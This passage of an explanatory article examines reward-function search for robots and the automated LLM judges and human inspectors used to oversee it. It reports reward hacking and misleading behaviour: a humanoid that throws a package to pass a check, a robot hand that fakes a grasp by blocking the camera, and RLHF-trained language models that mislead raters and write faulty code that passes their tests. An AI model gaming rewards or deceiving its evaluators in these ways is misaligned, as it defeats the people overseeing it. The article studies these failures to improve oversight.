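| Tabletop | Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tabletop | Handwritten | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Humanoid | RDA | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Eureka | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| Humanoid | Handwritten | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The two methods differ little on the tabletop tasks. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka succeeds slightly more often but follows the instruction less closely. The clearest example is the task in which its humanoid throws the package. The success check for that task measures only whether the box is within 10 centimeters of the target.

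The team also added RDA's features to Eureka one at a time, on the package task and a task in which a robot arm plugs in a charger. Starting each policy from the best earlier one raised alignment from 0.31 to 0.35. Adding the analysis of filmed rollouts then raised it to 0.82, and success from 0.55 to 0.83. Adding subtasks brought success to 1.0 but barely changed alignment. These results suggest that looking at the behavior accounts for most of RDA's advantage. RDA uses the judge's scores to choose the winner and its explanations to guide the next revision, and this test does not separate the two effects.

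So a judge can catch an error that the success metric misses, without a person watching. But the instruction, which Eureka also received, already specified pushing. HumanoidBench, the source of the humanoid tasks, has no written task descriptions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them to express what people intend. In doing so, they ruled out throwing before the search began, whereas the shippers in the two-worlds example didn't mention throwing in their text. RDA's result shows that a judge can enforce a stated requirement, but it leaves open whether a judge can identify one that was never written down.

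### What the alignment ratings leave untested

The alignment ratings come from another OpenAI model, GPT-4.1. It rated five videos of each policy four times, for a total of 60 ratings per task across three training seeds. Lee and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over GPT-5 to reduce the risk of the system grading its own work. Their appendix gives the full prompt and settings but reports no comparison with human ratings.

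Without a human observer, it is uncertain how much of the improvement from 0.47 to 0.70 people would confirm. Suppose GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 both overrate some kind of movement. RDA selects policies that GPT-5 rates highly, so it will tend to return policies that move that way, and GPT-4.1 will score them too highly. Eureka does not select by GPT-5's ratings, so it gets no such benefit. Asking GPT-4.1 four times averages out the randomness in its answers but does not remove any error it shares with GPT-5. Part of the improvement is surely real, because anyone can see the difference between throwing a box and pushing it.

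The appendix describes the alignment score as a rating from 1 to 5 divided by 5, which can't go below 0.2, yet the handwritten reward for the package task has a score of 0.08. The team probably used a different conversion from the one it describes.

The judge that picks the winners is also less independent of the rewards than the word "visual" suggests. GPT-5 receives the frames, the reward code, and the logged value of each reward component, with instructions to describe the behavior from the images and then classify success using the reward values. These values include a bonus given when the benchmark's success check passes, so the judge also receives information from the old F.

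One of the values in the package task has the name "hand contact", but the code never measures touch. In the revised reward, apart from a factor close to 1, each hand's value is

exp(−5d)

where d is the hand's distance in meters from the center of the box's rear face. Two palms pressed against the box, each 20 centimeters to one side of the center, get about 0.37. Two hands that hover 5 centimeters off the surface, each 5 centimeters to one side, get about 0.70 while touching nothing. A judge that relied on this number would prefer the hovering hands. The frames might correct the mistake, but a gap of 5 centimeters is hard to see in a picture of a whole humanoid.

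### A person who watches only the winner

Sony's reward search for the racing game Gran Turismo, the earlier case where premise 1 fails, uses an automated judge to save a person's time, not to replace the person. The agent's task is to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Ma, Subramanian and colleagues chose this vague wording to avoid building in their own ideas of a good reward.

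In each round, a language model writes ten rewards. A filter keeps the five that best match the judge's earlier preferences, and the system trains an agent on each. GPT-4.1 then compares the five agents in all ten pairs. It receives 15-second clips from up to the first three minutes of driving, along with the game's data for each frame, and describes how the two agents differ. A language model reads the descriptions and names the better agent in each pair, and a statistical model turns the ten choices into a ranking. One of the researchers then watches the top agent and writes comments for the next round. Over four rounds, that person comments on four of the 20 agents.

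The team ran ten searches with each of three versions of the system. The final agents raced against 19 computer-controlled cars, starting in last place. The team compared them with GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level agent, which was trained with a reward that experts had refined over a long period. An agent counted as valid if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents.

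| Version | Valid agents | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks the winner, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Only one reward per round, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Judge picks the winner, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The first and third versions use the same judge and differ only in who comments on the winner. If they were equally good, a difference as large as 10 against 3 would arise by chance about three times in a thousand. So a few comments from a person seem to have mattered a great deal, even though the judge ranked every agent.

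The comparison isn't quite fair to the model, though. It was instructed to remain objective and not to say whether a behavior was good or bad. The person had no such restriction, and the next prompt presented the person's comments as "ground truth". A model free to criticize might have done better than 3 out of 10.

Ma, Subramanian and colleagues checked their judge against ten people who knew the game. Each person compared 20 to 30 pairs of agents without knowing which reward had produced which agent.

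| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One person with another | 79% |
| Judge with people, using video and game data | 74% |
| Judge with people, using game data only | 71% |
| Judge with people, using video only | 63% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the judge with both kinds of input looks nearly as good as a person. But these figures compare one imperfect answer with another, and a short calculation gives a clearer picture. Assume that each pair has one better agent and that everyone errs independently. The probability p that a person picks the better agent then satisfies

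p² + (1 − p)² = 0.785

which gives p = 0.88. By the same reasoning, the judge picks the better agent 82% of the time with both inputs and 67% of the time with video alone. Its error rate is then 18% with both inputs and 33% with video, compared with 12% for a person.

The automated judge came close to the human observers because it could read the game's data, while they had only the video. It would lose that advantage wherever the simulator doesn't record what matters. The pairs also came from whole rounds, which included both good and bad agents. A search depends most on telling the best few agents apart, which is probably harder.

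The filter could in principle repeat the judge's mistakes, by rejecting rewards that conflict with them before any agent trains. It probably had little effect in these searches, because the team found that it predicts later preferences comfortably better than chance only after about 100 comparisons, and a search collects at most 40.

### A judge that writes its own metric

LEARN-Opt, the system in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, judges policies without a human observer or a camera. A language model reads a description of the robot and the goal, proposes a measurement, and writes code that computes it from logged positions and speeds. It also writes a rule for ranking policies by the result. The system does this three times and picks each round's winner by a vote among the three resulting programs, called analyzers.

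The researchers tested LEARN-Opt on five simulated tasks and scored the final rewards with metrics they had written by hand. LEARN-Opt's best rewards did about as well as Eureka's on most tasks, although only Eureka had used those metrics during its search. On a task where a four-legged robot has to run as fast as possible, LEARN-Opt's best reward reached an average speed of 8.07 on new seeds, compared with 7.82 for Eureka's.

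A model can therefore often write a metric that works as well as a person's. For a goal like running fast, both will presumably measure forward speed but not gait. If the handwritten metric leaves something out, a good imitation of it will leave out the same thing, and scoring the result with the handwritten metric can't reveal the omission.

The self-written metrics were also less reliable from one search to the next. When the researchers gave the same system their handwritten metrics, the average results improved on several tasks. For a small drone hovering at a target, the average distance from it fell from 0.64 to 0.35 on the training seed.

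The researchers also tested different numbers of analyzers. Adding more at first made the vote agree more often with the handwritten metrics, but going beyond three made no significant difference. The analyzers all come from one model reading one description, so they may be making the same mistakes.

### The judge becomes the success metric

Once a search ranks policies by a judge's ratings, those ratings are the success metric F, and the search can't catch errors the judge misses. For example, if the judge can't tell whether a washcloth touches a patient's skin, the search can select a reward that trains a policy to hold the cloth just above the skin.

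Some evidence from BIRD still favors automated judges. ERA-U, its judge-ranked recipe, placed ahead of every published supervised method except REvolve, and a bad judge could not have guided a search to that result.

BIRD also compared the judge's ratings with the benchmark scores on clips that people had rated. The human ratings differed from the scores by about 0.23 on average at every level of performance. The judge, Claude Opus 5, matched the human raters on low-scoring policies and did slightly better on intermediate ones. On high-scoring policies, its average difference almost doubled, to about 0.42. The team concludes that the judge is least reliable at telling a good policy from a very good one, which could limit how far a search guided by it can improve.

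That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, the comparison treats the benchmark score as correct, but robots that flailed got high scores on HumanoidBench, and a judge that marked them down would have been right. Second, a rating can't exceed 1, so differences this large on high scores must come mostly from ratings below the scores, and a judge that marked every good policy down by the same amount would still rank them correctly. The figure shows that the judge's ratings and the scores differ at the top of the scale, where a search makes its choices, but not how many of those choices were wrong.

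The judge rated some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome, and nothing in its ratings indicated that it couldn't see what happened. People noticed the problem when they looked at the clips, and the team rendered them again from a better view.

Part of the trouble may be the limited answers researchers allow. BIRD's human raters could mark a clip as impossible to judge, and did so 13 times. RDA's prompt allows GPT-5 only three scores, GPT-4.1 has to return a whole number from 1 to 5, and the model that compares racing agents can't declare a tie. Letting a judge answer "cannot tell" would be an easy improvement, but it would only help if the judge can detect when the evidence is insufficient.

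### How much a second judge adds

A natural response is to add another judge. Suppose that two judges each miss 20% of bad policies. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bad policy 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. In general, for judges that each miss a share p and whose errors have a correlation of ρ,

P( both miss ) = p² + ρ p (1 − p)

If two judges each miss 20% of errors and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, both miss 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 13.6%, of errors. The second judge then catches only about a third of the errors the first one misses, whereas an independent judge would catch four fifths.

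Several teams have measured such correlations for language models that judge text. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine judges, with pairs ranging from 0.16 to 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 judge configurations to check labels for online shopping data. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table applies these figures to the two judges with 20% miss rates.

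| Correlation | Where it comes from | Both judges miss | Second judge misses what the first missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Independent errors | 4.0% | 20% |
| 0.34 | Different families, *SynthAVE* | 9.4% | 47% |
| 0.39 | Average pair, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 10.2% | 51% |
| 0.53 | Same family, *SynthAVE* | 12.5% | 62% |
| 0.60 | Most similar pair, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 13.6% | 68% |

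The last column is the relevant one for RDA because GPT-4.1 rates policies that GPT-5 has already selected. If the two models err together as often as the same-family judges in *SynthAVE*, GPT-4.1 would miss about 62% of the bad policies that GPT-5 missed. Nobody has measured this figure for robot videos.

A search increases the risk because it gives bad policies many chances to get past the judges. Suppose a search includes ten bad policies, each of which wins if both judges miss its fault, and the judges' results on one policy don't affect their results on the next. If the two judges' errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad policy wins is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or 34%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6, the chance is 77%. In practice, later candidates are revisions of earlier ones and often have the same fault, so the judges may catch all of them or none.

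Larger panels help less than their size suggests. A standard formula converts n judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / ( 1 + (n − 1) ρ )

The nine judges, with a correlation of 0.39, are worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in that study, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The 21 configurations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 independent judges, though the panel still did better than any single member. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found less correlation, with ten judges worth 3.51, but changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

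Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it tended to mark wrong answers as right if it would have made the same mistake. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that judges favor models similar to themselves, and that across more than 100 open-weight models, mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

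All these measurements concern text. Judges of robot videos might share more errors because they all depend on the same camera, or fewer because models may differ more in how they process images. A search has another source of shared error when one model both writes the rewards and judges the results, as GPT-5 does in RDA and Claude Opus 5 does in BIRD. If the model is wrong about how to bathe a patient, that mistake may affect both the reward and the rating.

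### What would make a judge independent enough

In *scaling sameness*, Gradient Institute recommends combining different kinds of methods: human review, rule-based checks, and model judges with different training histories. It also advises treating unanimity in ambiguous or unfamiliar situations as a possible warning sign, which fits the 51 items that fooled all nine judges.

An automated judge would probably gain most from a sensor other than the camera. A force reading doesn't depend on the camera angle, so it would have exposed the dangerous scratching policy however harmless the video looked. BIRD similarly proposes giving a judge the robot's speed when the task is about speed, and ERA-U gives its judge data on the simulator's state. The readings have to come from the simulator, not the candidate reward, or the judge inherits errors like the "hand contact" value that never measured contact.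 Someone also has to know that force matters before setting a limit on it.

Different training data helps less, at least among current models. *SynthAVE* found judges within a family largely redundant. On its figures, replacing a second judge from the same family with one from another would reduce joint misses from 12.5% to 9.4%, still more than twice the rate for independent judges. The change is inexpensive, though, and does more than rewording the prompt.

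Neither step shows how often a particular judge is wrong about a particular kind of task. Measuring that requires people to rate some of the same behavior. Based on their grading experiment, Kim and colleagues similarly recommend measuring a judge's errors against known answers separately for each model it grades. In a reward search, the clips people rate should come from the policies the judge selected, since it can agree with people on ordinary policies and still fail on those.

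Checking a random sample of winners takes much less work than watching them all. Suppose that people watch 30 randomly chosen winners and find nothing wrong. If 10% of all winners were bad, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so the true share is probably lower. Ruling out a share of 1% with similar confidence takes about 300 clips, not many more than the BIRD raters watched. The result holds only for faults that people can see in the clips, and for the tasks, judge and search method that produced them. A new model that writes more inventive rewards may lead to behavior that was not in the sample, and people would then have to check the judge again.

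## What human inspection catches and misses

Checking an automated judge requires people who can recognize bad behavior. Premise 4 is that information about the goal must ultimately come from people, so it relies on the same ability. Several research teams have included people in the search or tested how well people judge trained systems' behavior.

### Searches guided by people

Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka with human comments. A person watched the humanoid run and described in plain language what to correct, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. The gait became safer and steadier as the person gave more comments.

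Twenty people then compared this humanoid with the one from the automatic search, and 15 preferred this one, although its forward speed was 5.58 and the other's was 7.53. The commenter had traded about a quarter of the speed for stability. If people had no preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. But all 20 people compared the same two videos, so the vote is weak evidence of how often comments help. A designer who meant "as fast as possible" in the task text literally would also prefer the faster humanoid, as the other five people did.

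*REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) lets people choose the winners as well. The original version uses human preferences as F, while BIRD tested an automatic variant that ranks by a score. In each round, GPT-4 writes 16 rewards and the system trains a policy on each. Ten people then each watch 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second clips and pick the better clip or declare a tie. Elo, the rating system used in chess, turns these choices into a score for each policy. The raters also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and GPT-4 receives their answers when it next revises the reward used to train that policy.

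The team ran seven rounds on each of three simulated tasks: driving a car, running as a humanoid, and opening a door with a robot hand. For comparison, they replaced the people with a handwritten metric and automatic training statistics. They also ran Eureka both ways. A fresh group of raters then compared the best policies, with these Elo scores:

| Task | REvolve, people | REvolve, metric | Eureka, people | Eureka, metric | Expert's reward |
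|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1575 | 1529 | 1499 | 1411 | 1397 |
| Humanoid | 1586 | 1514 | 1557 | 1434 | 1407 |
| Robot hand | 1594 | 1524 | 1522 | 1443 | 1415 |

For both methods and on all three tasks, raters preferred the policy from the human-guided search. The differences are moderate. On the usual Elo scale, the 72-point gap between the two REvolve humanoids means raters would choose the human-guided one about 60% of the time. The team used only two random seeds, and because people supplied both ratings and comments, the experiment can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the comments.

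The human-guided policies also did better on the handwritten metrics, even though only the other searches used those metrics for selection. So human guidance doesn't always reduce performance, although it did for Eureka's runner. Hazra and colleagues point out that the automatic feedback for the humanoid was sparse, mainly its velocity, while people could comment on much more.

Human inspection takes a lot of viewing. Ten people comparing 20 pairs each make 200 comparisons per round, or 1,400 over seven rounds. At the same rate per policy, the roughly 60,000 policies in BIRD's main results would require 750,000 comparisons.

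People who look at the raw material also find faults they were not asked to rate. In BIRD, they noticed the blocked camera views and the inaccurate task descriptions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) mentions a similar case in UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers from language models. A bug had distorted the ratings, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

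### What viewers cannot judge

Some faults don't show on video. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* notes that viewers can't see contact force and have trouble judging speed when the gait is poor. The people who rated REvolve's robot hand could see the door open, but not how hard the fingers pressed on the handle. Using new raters at the end corrected for the first group's personal tastes, but the new raters watched the same kind of clip and couldn't see the force either.

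BIRD's two raters also agreed less about how a task was done than about whether it was done, so one person's opinion of a gait is weaker evidence than one person's report that a drawer is open.

The reasons people give may be less reliable than their choices. Wu asked 50 online annotators to compare pairs of answers from language models, pick the better one and then justify the choice. In four of each person's 20 trials, the justification page presented the rejected answer as the one the person had picked. The annotators missed 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One annotator had chosen an answer that explained how the name "morning star" links Lucifer to Venus. When shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

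Both Eureka's trial and REvolve pass people's comments to the language model, which revises the reward in response. If people made up their reasons after the fact, the revision may fix something that was not the problem. But the experiment used unfamiliar text, and the annotators couldn't see the two answers side by side when they wrote their reasons. Hardly anyone would confuse a robot that throws a package with one that pushes it. The effect seems more likely with two similar gaits, which a search tends to produce in its later rounds.

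### Policies that only look successful

Training on human ratings can make a policy harder to judge. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on people's choices between short video clips. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This did not require an intention to deceive, because training reinforced whatever the raters approved of. The researchers then added lines to the scene to help the raters judge depth.

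Most later evidence concerns language models, which developers often train by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a *reward model* to people's ratings to predict which answers people will like, then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could still spot a model's wrong answers after such training. Raters had three minutes to check an answer about a long reading passage, or ten minutes to check a computer program. Training the model raised their approval of its answers by 6 to 14 percentage points, while the share of correct answers barely changed. In one version of the reading task, raters accepted 41% of wrong answers before training and 65% afterward. For programs, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 18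 points.

In the programming task, the reward and the human inspectors shared an error. Raters in a pilot study checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The team imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the raters' tests, and its code became harder to read. Adding raters who test programs in the same way would not have exposed these faults.

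Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems with the training setup. In the reading task, the software had cut the passages so short that about 87% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passages at all, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. Chandna and colleagues repeated one version of the reading experiment with full passages, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward while losing accuracy.

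They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, although they found that the software had also cut off about a third of the programming problems. They also don't dispute that training for approval can create an incentive to mislead. But their result changes what the original experiment is evidence for. The raters did accept more wrong answers, but in the reading task the model had little chance of learning to give right ones. If that explains the effect, the risk in robotics is greatest on tasks that are too hard for the training algorithm, where a policy can improve its rating only by looking more successful.

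More recent work also finds that approval and honesty can diverge. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), the evaluator gave perfect ratings to more than 80% of a language model's answers after RLHF, a 48% increase. On one benchmark, the model's answers also contained more unverified claims, empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, and true but misleading statements.

A reward search like REvolve puts less optimization pressure on human ratings than RLHF does. Each policy trains on reward code that doesn't involve viewers or cameras, so training doesn't push it toward a flattering camera angle. The ratings affect only which rewards survive and how GPT-4 revises them. Still, the search trains 112 policies in seven rounds, and picking those with the highest ratings favors policies that look better than they are, just as picking the highest F in the toy model favors a large error E.

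### How many clips to watch

Even a fault that is obvious on film may occur only rarely, so the earlier calculation for a sample of winners also applies to clips of a single policy. If the policy goes wrong in a share p of its rollouts, the chance that n randomly chosen clips all look fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

| Share of rollouts that go wrong | 3 clips | 20 clips | 300 clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 12% | Under 0.01% |
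| 1% | 97% | 82% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 99.7% | 98% | 74% |

RDA films three clips of each policy, which usually miss even a fault that occurs in one rollout out of ten. There is an 82% chance that twenty clips miss a fault that occurs in 1% of rollouts. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that occurs in a fraction p of rollouts, a person needs to watch about 3/p clips. At 35 seconds each, that means 300 clips and about three hours for a 1% fault, or 3,000 clips and 29 hours for a 0.1% fault.

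These figures assume that the viewer always notices the fault. If a viewer notices it only half the time, a 1% fault is as hard to find as a 0.5% fault, and 300 clips miss it 22% of the time. Watching more clips won't help if the camera can't show the fault.

Choosing clips by a logged measurement can save most of this work. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 rollouts include a violent push. A random sample of 20 clips will probably contain none of them, but the 20 with the highest peak force will contain all 10. This works only if the simulator records force and someone thinks to sort by it. Random clips are still necessary for finding faults nobody has anticipated.

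### Checking a reward without training on it

People can also read the reward code, which takes minutes and can expose faults that a video clip may not. A careful reader could see that Eureka's penalty for fast spinning shrinks as the object spins faster, or that RDA's "hand contact" value depends only on distance.

A missing term is much harder to notice, because the code has no line that looks wrong. If a reward for bathing a patient leaves out force, every line in it may still be sensible. A reader who lists what matters before opening the code can then look for each item, though the list will contain only what the reader has thought of. Reading can also raise false alarms. For example, the best reward in the hunger-and-thirst world looks like a mistake.

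Even experienced people find it hard to predict an agent's behavior from its reward code. Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the hunger-and-thirst world. When they saw only the rewards, they chose the one that trained better agents 65% of the time, and 55% of them did no better than guessing. One wrote that it is "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

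The researchers' measure for comparing a reward's ranking of behaviors with a person's, the *trajectory alignment coefficient*, is meant to help with this. A person first compares recorded behaviors in pairs. The designer then adds up the candidate reward for each behavior and checks whether the totals put each pair in the same order as the person did. If they agree on P pairs and disagree on Q, the coefficient is

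(P − Q) / √( (P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y) )

Here X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only in the person's ranking. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders match completely and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Computing it doesn't require training a policy on the candidate reward. Common kinds of reward shaping that leave the order unchanged also don't affect it, provided the behaviors being compared start from the same conditions.

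The four items in the earlier driving example form six pairs. The reward ranks only one pair differently than a typical person would, the parked car and the risky car that crashes one time in ten. With no ties, the coefficient is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

Without the risky car, three pairs remain, the reward and the person agree on all of them, and the coefficient is 1. The reward has the same fault as before, but no behavior in the set reveals it. Muslimani and colleagues therefore recommend a varied set, and collected theirs from agents partly trained on different rewards. In the hunger-and-thirst world, coefficients based on 12 recordings closely tracked those based on 1,200. That suggests a small sample can represent a large one, but if no agent in the large sample shows a behavior, neither sample can be used to check whether the reward and the person agree about it.

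In the user study, participants who saw the coefficient chose the better reward 93% of the time, and 95% when they also saw a chart of the two rankings. However, the researchers generated the "expert" ranking behind the coefficient from the task's metric, F, rather than getting it from a person, and then used F again to decide which choices were correct. The study shows that people find the coefficient easier to use than reward code, but it doesn't test whether a person's ranking would reveal an error in F.

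A later experiment, in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real human judgments. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips of a simulated lunar lander and marked the better landing in each. Eleven practitioners then saw 15 of the pairs and adjusted the eight weights of a reward to match the researcher's preferences. All of them could see the total reward for each clip, but only six also saw the coefficient.

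Policies trained on those six people's rewards landed on the pad in 63% of test runs, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups were very small, and the 20% and its standard error are consistent with one person succeeding almost every time and the other four almost never. Since both groups had the totals, the benefit apparently came from combining them into a single number. The work was still laborious, and people made an average of 44 adjustments each with the coefficient and 50 without it.

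### When an inspection becomes part of the metric

The coefficient was meant for checking rewards, but the 2026 paper also uses it as a training target. The team replaced the count of agreements with a smooth function that an algorithm could increase by adjusting a reward model. They proved that, with error-free preferences and in the limit where the smooth function becomes a sharp step, the best rewards are exactly those that agree with every recorded preference. After such training, a high coefficient on the same pairs is no longer evidence that the reward is right, because the algorithm adjusted the reward to raise it. A new test needs comparisons that the algorithm has not used.

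Human inspection becomes part of the success metric, F, when a search uses it to choose among candidates. The raters' choices in REvolve are F, just as an automated judge's ratings would be, so the search can't catch faults that the raters miss. A second panel can check the first, but its ratings also become part of F if the search starts using them. The same is true of any further panel, so some inspection has to stay outside the search.

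An experiment by Wu illustrates why the score inside the loop can't catch these errors. Wu trained reward models on human preferences after reversing some of the labels, then used each model to pick the best of up to 64 answers to a prompt. When half of the labels were reversed, they no longer carried any information, and the model's picks were no better than random according to a model trained on the original labels. But the scores that the corrupted model gave its own picks kept rising as the number of answers grew, because the highest score in a larger batch tends to be higher even if the scores mean nothing.

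Hazra and colleagues kept part of their inspection separate by using new raters for the final comparison. A more independent check would also use different evidence, such as force readings or another camera angle.

Keeping an inspection separate from the search is hardest when it finds a fault, because the designer will want to search again. Suppose that 90% of searches on a difficult task return a bad policy, and that the final inspection misses 20% of bad policies. Out of 100 searches, the inspection accepts 10 good policies and 18 bad ones. A designer who repeats the search with new seeds until a policy passes will get a bad one 64% of the time (18 out of 28). Correcting the metric is better than repeating the search, because it can reduce the share of bad policies that reach the inspection.

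When people look also determines which errors they can find.

| Time of inspection | What people examine | What they can catch | What they are likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the search | The task text and the code for F | Reversed instructions, omissions they already care about, exploits they think to try | Behavior nobody has imagined |
| During the search | Clips of winners and losers | Odd behavior while it is still cheap to correct, good behavior that F rejects | Rare faults and faults that don't show on film |
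| After the search | Many rollouts of the final policy | Unexpected behavior and, with enough clips, rare faults | Better policies that the search discarded |

Inspecting the metric before training saves the most time, because it can prevent hundreds of hours of wasted training. Besides reading the metric, a designer can write scripts that try to exploit it, as the BIRD team did.

During the search, people tend to watch only the winning policies, as the commenter did in the Gran Turismo system of Ma, Subramanian and colleagues. They therefore miss cases where the success metric F rejects a good reward, such as the steady runner that loses to a flailing one. A few clips of losing policies from each round would reveal these cases.

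Only the final inspection covers the policy people will use, and it needs the most clips. A designer with time for 400 clips could watch 20 in each of five rounds, half from winners and half from losers, and keep 300 for the final policy. Those 300 clips would give the designer a 95% chance of seeing a visible fault that occurs in 1% of the policy's rollouts.
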